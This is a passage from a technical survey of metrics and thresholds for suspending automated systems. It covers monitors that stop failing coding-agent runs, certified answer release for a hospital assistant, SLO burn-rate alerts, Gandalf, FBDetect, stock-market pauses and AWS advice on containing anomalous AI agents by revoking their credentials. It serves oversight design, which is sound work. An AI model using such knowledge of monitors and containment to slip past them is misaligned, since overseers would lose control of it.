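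In the test, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 runs that would have succeeded. The false-positive rate was 13.6%, but with so few successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. Stopping runs early saved 34.5% of tokens, the small pieces of text that determine the cost of running a language model.

With early stopping, the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19, even though the share of finished runs that solved their task rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. The higher share therefore doesn't show that the agent improved. The agent solved about 32% more tasks per token, so early stopping is worthwhile if the owner can use the saved tokens on other tasks. If every task matters, the loss of three solutions may outweigh the savings.

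Chen and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error, assuming that new successful runs resemble past successful ones and new failures resemble past failures. A new language model or a different kind of task could break this assumption and invalidate the limits, so the stopping rule needs a separate drift monitor.

### Releasing only certified answers

In *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), the system starts with no permission to act and is granted it as evidence accumulates. The paper's example is a hospital assistant that answers medical questions. Its contract allows at most 5% of the answers it releases to fail an automatic check, such as one on dosages.

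The assistant produces five answers to each question. The confidence score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The software considers 15 possible thresholds for this score and maintains an e-process for each, which measures the evidence that answers meeting the threshold will fail the check less than 5% of the time. It releases answers under the most permissive threshold for which the evidence is strong enough. If no threshold qualifies, it releases nothing.

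The automatic check also covers answers that the assistant withholds, so outcome labels keep arriving during a suspension, unlike in the restart program. But if the check finishes before the assistant has to respond, the hospital could withhold every answer that fails, so the method is mainly useful when the result arrives too late for that.

Certification can take a long time. Suppose 2% of all answers fail the check and the permitted chance of a wrong certificate is 5%. Because the software tests 15 thresholds, the evidence must reach about 490 instead of the 20 that a single test requires. The best possible stake would reach that level after about 510 answers. The stake in Khosravi and Huo's formula is far more cautious and needs about 6,300. They prove that no method can improve on how the required time grows as the failure rate approaches the limit, but the actual number of answers needed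 can still differ greatly between methods with the same growth.

Old evidence can also keep a threshold certified after conditions change. If the failure rate in this example rises to 10% after 10,000 answers, the threshold remains certified for roughly another 3,500 answers. Khosravi and Huo therefore describe a version that restarts at set times and discards old certificates.

The guarantee allows the failure rate of released answers to exceed 5% by a margin that shrinks as the assistant releases more answers, plus an allowance for drift. The margin depends on two constants whose values are unspecified. If both were 1, the margin would be about 26 percentage points after 100 released answers and 2.4 points after 10,000. Such a guarantee would be of little use to a hospital worried about its first hundred answers.

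The tests included 480 streams from eight collections of questions, 160 streams with deliberately difficult shifts, and 10,300 rounds with models that kept learning during use. Khosravi and Huo report that, of ten methods, only theirs met its error guarantee in every setting without refusing to answer altogether.

### One run and a standing permission

The four studies use different definitions of a mistake, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

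| System | What counts as a mistaken alarm or decision | Cost of the fallback | Real or simulated drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift2Act | A response while the error rate is within the limit | A fixed charge for handing cases to people | Real images, mostly with changes that the researchers arranged |
| Checks on agents | Flagging a correct run | About one extra model call per run | Mostly simulated tasks; agents' own errors in the main comparison |
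| Early stopping of coding agents | Stopping a run that would have succeeded | Three of 22 solutions lost | Real software faults, no deliberate drift |
| Certified answers | Certifying an unsafe threshold | Unanswered questions | Arranged shifts, and models that changed as they learned |

Only Drift2Act directly addresses the main question, because it changes how the classifier may treat all later cases. Stopping an agent's run affects one task, and the next run starts with the same authority. The certified-answer method comes between the two, because each decision concerns one answer but the threshold applies to later answers until it changes.

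The evidence for drift is a lasting rise in the share of runs that fail, which the company can track by comparing it with a frozen baseline on a control chart. A correct alarm about one run isn't necessarily evidence of drift. In the coding test, 82% of runs failed without any deliberate change in conditions, so an operator who withdrew the agent's permission after one stopped run would have to withdraw it almost immediately.

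How well this works depends on the run-level alarm. The table assumes that the share of failing runs doubles from 20% to 40% and that each alarm keeps the detection and false-positive rates from its test. The last column uses Lorden's formula to show how many more runs a chart would need to make its false alarms ten times rarer.

| Alarm for single runs | Share flagged when 20% fail | Share flagged when 40% fail | Added delay (runs) |
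|---|---|---|---|
| Both of Dubey's checks (new runs) | 19% | 37% | 24 |
| Dubey's behavioural monitor | 25% | 32% | 170 |
| Rules for stopping coding agents | 17% | 20% | 660 |

A monitor can save money on individual runs and still give poor evidence about whether the system should keep its permission to act. The coding rules miss most failures and stop some good runs, so a doubling of failures hardly changes the number of alarms. The table's estimates are also optimistic, because the drift that causes more failures could change the detection rates too.

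Early stopping also means that nobody learns whether a stopped run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues could count the three mistakes because they knew how every run had ended without intervention. A company using the monitor in production could let a random tenth of flagged runs continue, if finishing them is safe. If a larger share of those runs succeeds than in the original test, the company should suspend the stopping rule and test it again, even if the agent is still working well.

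## Records from monitoring in large software services

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Netflix have published accounts of how they use live metrics to control changes to their services. The automated action is usually releasing a new software version, and the fallback is keeping the old one.

### Error budgets and burn rates

A *service-level objective* (SLO) is a reliability target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The *error budget* is the share of requests that may fail, here 0.1%. The *burn rate* is the current error rate divided by the rate the target allows. The budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

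Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in a book on running reliable services, judges alerts by four criteria: precision, recall, detection time and reset time. Precision and recall here refer to significant events, meaning those that use a large part of the budget. *Reset time* is how long an alert continues after the problem ends. Simple rules do badly on at least one criterion:

| Rule for a 99.9% target | Time to detect a total outage | Main weakness |
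|---|---|---|
| Errors above 0.1% over 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds | Up to 144 alerts a day for a service that still meets its target |
| Errors above 0.1% over 36 hours | 2 minutes | The alert continues for about 36 hours |
| Errors above 0.1% for an unbroken hour | 1 hour | The outage has already used 140% of the budget |
| Errors above 3.6% over one hour | 2 minutes | A 3.5% error rate uses up the budget in 20.5 hours without an alert |

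Google therefore recommends several alerting rules at once, each with a long and a short window. An alert starts only when the burn rate is above the threshold in both windows. The long window shows that the errors have used a significant part of the error budget, and the short one shows that they are still happening.

| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used by the long-window threshold | Response |
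|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page an engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |

In the chapter's example, 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The first rule's threshold is 14.4 × 0.1% = 1.44%. The five-minute average passes it after about half a minute, and the one-hour average passes it after 60 × 1.44/15 = 5.8 minutes, when the alert starts. Once the errors stop, the five-minute average falls below the threshold in about 4.5 minutes and the alert ends. With the one-hour window alone, the alert would have continued for about 54 minutes after the errors stopped.

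A quick reset helps the engineer who receives the page. But if the alert controls whether an automated action may run, suspending a harmful action would clear the alert within five minutes, so the suspension would have to remain in force after the alert clears.

Burn-rate alerts compare the service with a fixed limit, so they are closer to the tests against a tolerance than to a forecast band. If the company treats its 5% limit on harmful restarts as an error budget, a 6% harm rate is a burn rate of 1.2, which can trigger only the slowest rule. If the rate jumps from 2% to 6%, that rule's three-day average passes 5% after about 54 hours. The e-detector took 2.6 days, or about 62 hours, but unlike the burn-rate rule, it also limited false alarms when the true rate was exactly 5%.

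The fastest rule would be almost useless for restarts, because 72% of them would have to cause harm before it triggered. Google describes the same problem for a service with a 90% target, where even a total outage can't reach a burn rate of 14.4. The company would have to choose thresholds that suit its own limit.

Rarely used services have the opposite problem. If a service with a 99.9% target receives ten requests an hour, a single failure gives an hourly burn rate of 100 (the chapter prints 1,000, apparently by mistake) and uses 14% of the monthly error budget. Engineers can add artificial requests, group related services or lower the target. But artificial requests may succeed while real users see errors, and grouping services can hide the failure of a small one.

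If a service has a 99.999% availability target, a total outage uses up its monthly error budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected the metric. Google suggests releasing a change to 1% of users first, so that a total failure for those users would take 43 minutes to use up the same budget. When an action can do harm this quickly, limiting its scope in advance protects users better than a faster alarm.

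### Freezing releases

An error budget can also directly determine whether a team may release changes. Thurgood (2018) gives a rule for an example game service in *Example Error Budget Policy*. The service receives a million requests in four weeks and has a 99.9% target, so its budget is 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds that budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its target. The reasoning is that changes cause roughly 70% of outages.

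This alarm rule narrows permission instead of removing it. The freeze on releases applies whatever the cause, so if a company-wide network failure used up the budget, the team may continue to develop new features but can't release them. If people disagree about the calculation or the required action, the chief technology officer decides.

The weak point is the rule for resuming releases. If traffic is steady, a total outage of 50 minutes exceeds the four-week budget of 40 minutes. The freeze then lasts about four weeks, until enough of the outage has dropped out of the window, whether engineers fix the cause the same day or never fix it. Thurgood reduces the risk of resuming releases with the cause unfixed by adding a second rule. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority task to address the root cause. But the policy doesn't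 make releases wait until the team has finished that task.

Unlike the restart program, the game service still has its metric during a suspension, because people keep playing. But the metric then measures the old version, so it can't show whether the next release will be safe.

Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic step and a last resort, and suggests first agreeing to spend more of the team's time on reliability. Thurgood's policy is a template, so it provides no evidence that freezes reduce outages.

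### Testing a new version on a few users

A freeze blocks good releases along with bad ones. Companies judge a single release with a *canary test*, which gives the new version to a small share of users before everyone else. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes Netflix's system, which randomly assigns a small portion of traffic either to the new version or to a copy of the old one, so a lasting difference between the groups must come from the software.

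Netflix's earlier canary software used ordinary significance tests, which developers ran repeatedly to catch faults early. To limit the resulting false alarms, Lindon and colleagues replaced these tests with anytime-valid ones based on confidence sequences.

They also test more than the mean. One of Netflix's main metrics is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. If a new version slows down users with poor connections and slightly speeds up everyone else, the mean can stay the same while the service gets worse for the users most likely to leave. Let F(x) be the share of videos that start within x milliseconds. The hypothesis that the new version is no worse is

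F_new(x) ≥ F_old(x) for every x

and the test rejects it if the new version's share is clearly lower at any x.

For a single look at n videos in each group, both curves are accurate at every x to within

√[log(4/α) / (2n)]

with probability at least 1 − α. If α is 5%, a gap of 20 percentage points shows up after about 220 videos per group, but a gap of 5 points takes about 3,500. A test with a fixed size, planned to detect the smaller gap, would expose 3,500 users even to the larger fault. A sequential test needs somewhat wider margins, but it can stop after several hundred. *Anytime-valid* methods can gain further time by adjusting for differences between users. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that such an adjustment clearly shortened canary tests of the same delay metric.

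Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, which ends a canary test when the confidence limits rule out a difference large enough to matter. The test can therefore end with an alarm or with strong evidence that the new version is safe, and developers know in advance the largest number of observations it can need.

However, a canary test can't show that an old permission is out of date. Both groups run at the same time, so a change in conditions that affects them equally cancels out. If ageing disks raised the harm rate from 2% to 6% under both the old and the new version of the restart program, the test would show no difference. The company would need to compare the current harm rate with the rate in the original trials, or with the rate on servers that engineers repair.

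### Stopping a rollout that has already begun

Some faults appear only after a release has reached many kinds of machine. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses a system called Gandalf to watch releases as they spread and to stop those that cause faults. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports on more than 18 months of the system's use. Azure had over 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received more than one, so Gandalf had to determine which rollout had caused a fault as well as detect the fault.

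Gandalf first uses Holt-Winters forecasts, based on the past 30 days, to find faults that have become unusually frequent. An hourly count more than four standard deviations from its forecast is an anomaly. For each recent rollout, Gandalf then calculates

score = Σ w(i) × log[(P(i) − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

P(i) is the number of times the fault followed the rollout on the same machine within window i. The windows are 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period since the rollout, with weights w(i) of 8, 4, 2 and 1. B is the number of times the fault occurred in the 72 hours before the rollout. If a fault occurred 35 times in the hour after a rollout and 5 times before it, the first term is 8 × log(31/6) = 13.1. If it occurred only 10 times in that hour, the term is zero.

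Several rollouts may have happened at about the same time, so Gandalf also requires that at least 80% of the machines with the fault received the rollout in question. Among the rollouts that meet this requirement, it identifies the one with the highest score as the cause, gradually reducing the weight of older rollouts. A classifier trained on past cases then determines whether the fault affects enough machines and customers to justify stopping the rollout.

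A fast version of this analysis reaches a decision in about 5 minutes, and a more thorough one takes about 3 hours. The total delay can be much longer than this processing time if the fault appears late. In one case, a network update caused crashes 24 to 72 hours after installation, and Gandalf still identified the update responsible.

Li and colleagues report that the system caught 155 critical failures over eight months in software on the machines that run customers' programs, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. The recall figure means no bad rollout caused a high-severity outage, so a missed fault with milder effects wouldn't count against it. These figures come from the company that built and operates the system, and outsiders can't check them.

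In Azure's management services, Gandalf stopped 39 of more than 1,200 regional deployments, 2 of them wrongly, and missed 2 faulty ones. Its precision was therefore 37/39, or 94.9%, as published. Its recall was also 94.9%, because it caught 37 of the 39 faulty deployments. The published recall of 99.8% matches what counting the 2 misses against all deployments would give (1,198/1,200), instead of against only the faulty ones.

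Gandalf's high precision also depends on the share of deployments that are faulty, which is about 3% here. If faults were as rare as harmful drift in the restart example (0.03% of hours), only about 14% of Gandalf's alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

Engineers had also used their knowledge to give 47% of fault types a non-standard weight, for example to ignore restarts that an update was supposed to cause. Removing the adjustments for new fault types reduced recall by 73%.

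People could also override Gandalf. In one case it stopped an update because of failures in a different component. The team that made the update said the failures were unrelated, and the release manager let it continue. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team investigated and found that the update had caused the failures. The staged rollout limited the damage from the mistaken override. Li and colleagues say that engineers came to trust the system because it shows its evidence, and that many teams now wait for its approval before moving to the next region.

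### Finding very small regressions

A *regression* is a change that makes software slower or less reliable. Meta's FBDetect looks for regressions after a release is in general use. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *FBDetect* that the system monitors about 800,000 time series and can detect an increase in processor use of 0.005 percentage points. On one platform with over half a million servers, the roughly 80 regressions a year between 0.005 and 0.01 points would together have wasted about 4,000 servers.

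Such a small rise is invisible in a service's total processor use, so FBDetect measures *subroutines*, the small units that make up a program. Software regularly records which subroutines each server is running, and if one appears in 8 of 100 samples, it accounts for 8% of processor use. A rise of 0.005 percentage points in a subroutine that normally accounts for 0.1% is a relative increase of 5%, which is much easier to detect.

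The same idea could help the restart program. If restarts began to harm 51% of failing disks, as in the first section, a chart for slow-writing servers alone would gain almost twice as much evidence as the overall chart per restart of any kind. Making false alarms ten times rarer would then delay detection by about 47 more restarts on that chart, compared with 86 on the overall chart.

Monitoring more series also produces more false alarms, so FBDetect mostly filters them out. The table covers sudden changes over one month on Meta's largest platform of this kind.

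| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Changes detected | 3,960,000 |
| After removing changes that soon reversed | 10,800 |
| After removing seasonal patterns | 8,500 |
| After removing changes below the size threshold and repeated detections | 4,600 |
| After a first merging of changes with a likely common cause | 1,100 |
| After removing cost shifts | 650 |
| After a second merging | 210 |

The first filter removes 99.7% of candidates, mostly the effects of server failures, maintenance and brief surges in traffic. Experiments with artificial drift seldom include this much natural disturbance, so records from live systems are valuable. The filter checks whether the metric stays high after the change, which takes time. The settings for the smallest regressions include six extra hours of data, and the settings for regressions of three points or more include none.

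A *cost shift* happens when developers move code from one subroutine to another. The second subroutine then uses more processor time, but the program as a whole doesn't. FBDetect checks the total for the larger group of subroutines and drops the alarm if that total has hardly changed.

With slower changes included, FBDetect reported 217 regressions that month. Developers confirmed 49 as real and 21 as false, 15 of which were cost shifts. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether they were real, and took no action on the remaining 24. Precision was 70% among the cases labeled real or false, but for all 217 it could be anywhere from 23% to 90%, because the other 147 never received a label.

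Missed regressions are harder still to count, because people are unlikely to notice a 0.005-point rise that FBDetect has missed. Yoon and colleagues examined the platform's four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect had detected the problem in two of them, but developers didn't act in time to prevent the incidents. In the third, the developer hadn't connected the relevant metric to FBDetect, and the fourth wasn't caused by a change in code or settings. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

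Yoon and colleagues also compared FBDetect with detection software from Yahoo. The only Yahoo method with a tolerable number of false alarms missed 84% of real regressions. They assumed that FBDetect missed none, but every confirmed regression in the test came from FBDetect's reports, so the test couldn't have revealed any it missed. The test therefore supports the claim about missed regressions less well than the claim that FBDetect's filters remove false alarms.

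### Warnings that people ignore

Meta also tests software before release with ServiceLab, a system that warns developers but lets them decide whether to release a change. Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale*, studied 486 code changes that both ServiceLab and FBDetect had flagged. In 482 cases, developers had ignored ServiceLab's warning and released the change. Of these, 262 were real regressions and 220 were false alarms.

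If a developer heeds a warning and withdraws the change, the change never reaches FBDetect. The sample therefore consists almost entirely of ignored warnings, and the 99% figure doesn't mean that developers ignore 99% of all warnings. The sample also leaves out false warnings that FBDetect didn't repeat, so the overall share of false warnings could be higher than the 46% found here.

As a rough estimate from these counts, an automatic block would have prevented 262 regressions and needlessly delayed 220 changes. That is worthwhile if a regression does more than about 84% as much harm as a needless delay. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers won't trust a tool with many false alarms, even when it is right. Both points matter for an automated action, since a block that is often wrong gives people a reason to bypass it.

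### Old permissions and automated repair

Gandalf and FBDetect mostly compare current data with the past 10 to 30 days, so they share the weakness of rolling bands. If a subroutine's processor use rose by 0.004 percentage points every ten days, FBDetect would be unlikely to report it with its usual ten days of history. After a year, the total rise would be about 0.15 percentage points, three times the median regression on Meta's platform.

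Drift in production metrics matters more as software begins to repair faults as well as find them, because a repair that used to work can fail after hardware, programs or workloads change. sysdesign-wiki's *FBDetect*, which summarizes a Meta engineering post of 16 April 2026, reports that FBDetect now finds thousands of regressions a week at Meta. The tool sends its findings to people and, since 2026, also to a system called the AI Regression Solver.

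In this arrangement, the software starts a task when an alarm fires, whereas in the restart example it loses permission to act, so false alarms have different consequences. If the 70% precision among confirmed reports still held, about three in ten tasks would be attempts to fix code that wasn't broken. An automated system might change healthy code in response to a false report that a developer could dismiss.

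The number of regressions found also doesn't show how many repairs succeed. To decide whether the solver should keep its authority, Meta would need outcome labels for the repairs, such as whether the regression disappeared and whether engineers later had to undo the change.

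## Laws, market rules and standards that suspend action on a metric

The companies in the previous section chose their own thresholds and could change them. In US stock trading, a shared rule sets the threshold, and exchanges must stop trading a stock if its price stays at the edge of a band.

### Limit up-limit down

On May 6, 2010, many US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The exchanges then wrote a rule called *limit up-limit down*, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, approved in 2012 as a trial. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current values. The *reference price* is the mean price of a stock's trades over the past five minutes, and the band extends a fixed percentage above and below it:

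| Previous day's closing price | Large stocks and heavily traded funds | Other stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double, except for the 10% group. The reference price changes only if the new mean differs from it by at least 1%.

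A large stock with a reference price of $25 has a price band from $23.75 to $26.25, and exchanges must prevent trades outside it. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, or the highest bid to buy rises to $26.25, the stock enters a *limit state*. It leaves that state if traders fill or cancel all orders at the limit within 15 seconds. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute trading pause.

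A weaker warning, the *straddle state*, occurs when the best bid is below the band while the best offer is still inside it, or the reverse. According to the LULD Plan's overview, the listing exchange may then pause trading if the stock is behaving abnormally, but doesn't have to.

In 2025 there were 1,038,459 straddle states, 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses. The rule covers about 10,800 securities, so the average was one pause per security per year. Pausing on every limit state would have produced about nine times as many pauses, so the 15-second wait filters out most alarms. The wait does little harm because exchanges are already blocking trades outside the band.

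Like other rolling bands, this one can't detect a slow decline. If a large stock falls by 1% a minute and its trades are evenly spread, its price will stay within about 3.5% of the reference price. It won't reach a 5% band, even though it will have lost 45% of its value after an hour. This is appropriate for a rule meant to stop sudden, erroneous prices, since a stock can lose half its value for good reasons.

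### August 24, 2015

The rule had its hardest early test on August 24, 2015. Between 9:30 and 9:45 that morning, more than 20% of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below their previous closing price, according to the SEC staff study *Equity Market Volatility*.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the study's count of 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share. These 327 products averaged about three halts each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

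A separate circuit breaker pauses the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%. It did not trip because much of the index was based on three-day-old prices, according to the study's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index uses prices from each stock's listing exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices. It fell by only 5.2%, while the value of the largest fund that tracks it, calculated from live trades, fell by 8%. An index based on live trades would therefore have passed the 7% trigger.

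The halts may also have disturbed the prices of related investments. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) presents a consulting firm's study of 462 funds and their options, which are rights to buy or sell a fund's shares at a set price. The consultants counted 90 funds with at least one halt. (The SEC's covering memo says that 90 had none, apparently by mistake.) Options on the halted funds went longer without firm prices, even when the consultants excluded the halts.

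Three of the funds track the S&P 500. Trading in one of them, IVV, halted twice, and between the halts its bid-ask spread rose to more than 250 times its usual size. The other two funds' spreads were about six times their usual size.

This doesn't prove that the halts caused the disturbance, because funds whose trading was already breaking down were more likely to be halted. The consultants call their work exploratory. They found that when options on IVV were trading, their bid-offer gaps were similar to those of options on the other two funds. They suggest looking at option prices just before each halt. If those prices were still good, halting the fund probably did less to protect investors.

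### How the exchanges changed the rule

Stocks were halted repeatedly partly because of how trading resumed after a pause. Under the old rule, other exchanges could resume trading ten minutes after a pause began, even if the listing exchange had not reopened the stock. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) ended this. A pause now lasts until the listing exchange reopens trading by its own procedure, and nobody may trade the stock without a price band. If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening, the others may resume, with bands three times the usual width for the first 30 seconds. The plan's website overview still describes the older rule.

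The listing exchanges also changed their reopening auctions, which collect orders during a pause and set a price at which buyers and sellers can trade. If an auction cannot set a price within its permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range in steps. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), these changes took effect in November 2017 and worked well in the volatile markets of February 2018. When the order was issued, they had not yet been tested on a morning like August 24.

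Another amendment changed how the rule sets the first reference price for a stock that has not traded at the opening. The rule used to take this price from quotes, which could be far from any realistic price. It now uses the previous day's closing price, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses* explains. The SEC reports that the number of pauses then fell significantly, so many earlier pauses had come from bad reference prices.

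The width of the band also caused false alarms. Until the 2019 amendment ended the practice, bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. Limit states and pauses clustered at 9:45, when the bands narrowed, even in stocks whose prices were not volatile. Based on past data, removing the wide bands could have quadrupled the number of limit states and pauses in stocks at the opening, but the exchanges expected traders to adjust their quotes to the narrower band. Estimates from past data can't settle such a question because they leave out how people respond to the new band.

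Evidence that the rule works is favourable but mixed. SEC economists found less extreme short-lived volatility than under the simpler circuit breaker it replaced, although the result depended on their method. Another analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades in smaller stocks, but it used data from before the correction to the reference price, which could explain the difference. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2019 and required annual reports on its performance. According to the report for 2025, the bands did not need recalibrating.

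A different design is due to start on December 6, 2026, when exchanges expect to begin trading overnight. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each stock will have one price band, fixed for the whole night. The band will run from 20% below the lower of the official close and the last sale by 7:45 p.m. to 20% above the higher of the two. Limits will be wider for low-priced stocks and for funds that use borrowing to magnify returns. If a stock closes at $50 and its last sale by 7:45 p.m. is at $54, its band will run from $40 to $64.80.

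Exchanges will block trades outside that band but won't automatically pause trading. The listing exchange may halt the stock if the band is preventing traders from finding a price, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the night. An overnight reopening auction might not produce a reliable price because few traders are active, so it makes sense to wait for a busier session.

### Safety performance indicators

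A rule can specify one metric for all stock prices, but no single metric covers the ways a self-driving vehicle can become unsafe. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, therefore starts from a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is safe enough. Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of the standard, has developed the idea of a *safety performance indicator*, which is a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A measure of how smoothly a car takes corners is a safety performance indicator only if some claim about safety depends on it.

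*ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) lists three things for the indicators to track: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. The second is especially useful for detecting drift. The safety case for the restart program would assume that unresponsive servers have hung processes, as they did in the trials. Suppose engineers inspect 24 randomly chosen restarts a day, and four in nine unresponsive servers now have a failing disk. On an average day, the engineers would find about ten servers with failing disks, where the trials had found none, but only one or two harmful restarts. An indicator that tracks the assumption would therefore reveal the change within a day, long before the harm rate did.

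A breach can also occur by chance. Suppose a safety case claims that a car causes a certain dangerous event at most once in a million kilometres, and the first event comes within 100,000 kilometres. The measured rate is then at least ten times the limit. But a car whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of an event that early. Developers therefore need to set the threshold with the statistical methods described earlier, or a breach won't justify concluding that the claim is false.

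After a breach, UL 4600 requires the developer to diagnose and fix the root cause. That may mean changing the vehicle, or correcting the safety case if the claim was wrong but the vehicle is still safe enough. The standard requires developers to define metrics and thresholds but sets no numerical values. It also doesn't require every vehicle to stop as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold. The developer has to decide what the vehicles may do during the investigation, and could choose one of the graded responses described earlier.

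### The EU's duty to suspend use

The EU's AI Act requires suspension but sets no numerical threshold for it. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act divides monitoring between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe and to pass relevant information back. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities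 without undue delay.

Other parts of the Act require the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in those instructions. But neither article sets the metric value at which a deployer must suspend use. In the earlier example of 8 harmful restarts in 200, there was a 32% chance that the true harm rate was above the company's limit. The Act doesn't specify whether such a chance is reason enough to suspend. Its wording ("may") suggests that a deployer shouldn't wait for proof of harm, which would make the duty stricter than a typical alarm rule. But two hospitals with the same data could reasonably reach different decisions.

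Article 26 also doesn't specify what evidence would allow the deployer to resume using the system. The deployer could agree with the provider in advance on a threshold for suspending use and a test for resuming it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The duties would apply to the restart program only if it counted as an AI system and had a high-risk use, such as serving as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

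### Approval for changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI programs. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. The plan describes future changes to the software, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the test method should include acceptance criteria. If a change is within the authorized plan and meets those criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

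Such a plan contains a metric, a threshold and a response, but they govern whether the manufacturer may change the software, not whether anyone may keep using it. For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to release a retrained tumour detector if it finds at least 90% of tumours. If a hospital then buys a new scanner and the existing version's detection rate falls to 80%, the plan doesn't by itself require anyone to stop using that version, because the threshold applies to the next one. Other rules, such as those on recalls and on reporting injuries, still apply.

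In September 2025, the FDA published a request for public comment titled *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*. It asked which metrics hospitals and manufacturers use after deployment, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance declines. The request set no requirements, and it is evidence that the regulator was still looking for good practice on triggers and responses.

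### A vendor's advice for AI agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing provider, recommends that its customers set up automatic suspension for AI agents. The recommendation is not binding and relies mainly on AWS's own products. The AWS pages include no measurements of false alarms, delay or prevented harm.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent, such as which tools it chooses and how often it passes a task to a person. Software then calculates a band of expected values for each metric. Performance anomalies go to automated investigation, behavioural ones to human review, and security-related ones to immediate escalation.

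AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes an automatic response to severe anomalies. The software first saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations for investigators. It then attaches a rule to the agent's account that denies every request, and signals dependent systems to switch to a fallback. AWS warns against only stopping the program, because someone could restart it with the same credentials. More than one person must authorize restoring the agent, and customers should test the procedure every three months.

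Revoking credentials is a strong form of suspension because it works without the agent's cooperation. But it can interrupt an action halfway, for example after the restart program has shut down a server, so the company would need a separate process authorized to finish or undo such actions. The AWS rule covers only access through the agent's AWS account, so the company would also have to cancel any passwords or keys for outside services.

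AWS recommends updating baselines weekly for agents still under development and monthly or less often for stable ones, because a fixed baseline would eventually flag normal behaviour. AWS also expects its method to catch slow changes, but a regularly updated baseline can shift with those changes and fail to flag them, so a customer would need a fixed limit as well.

### Who sets the band, who stops and who restarts

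| Regime | Who sets the band | Is suspension automatic? | What restores permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit up-limit down, daytime | Exchanges, with SEC approval | Yes, after 15 seconds in a limit state | Reopening by the listing exchange |
| Limit up-limit down, overnight (from December 2026) | Exchanges, with SEC approval | No, the listing exchange decides | A later trading session |
| UL 4600 | The developer | Not required | No fixed test; the developer must fix the root cause |
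| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 72 | Nobody; the provider names the metrics | No, but the deployer must suspend use if it sees a risk | Not specified |
| FDA change control plans | The manufacturer, with FDA authorization | No suspension of the current version | Not applicable |
| AWS guidance | The customer, using past behaviour | Yes, above a chosen severity | Approval by more than one person |

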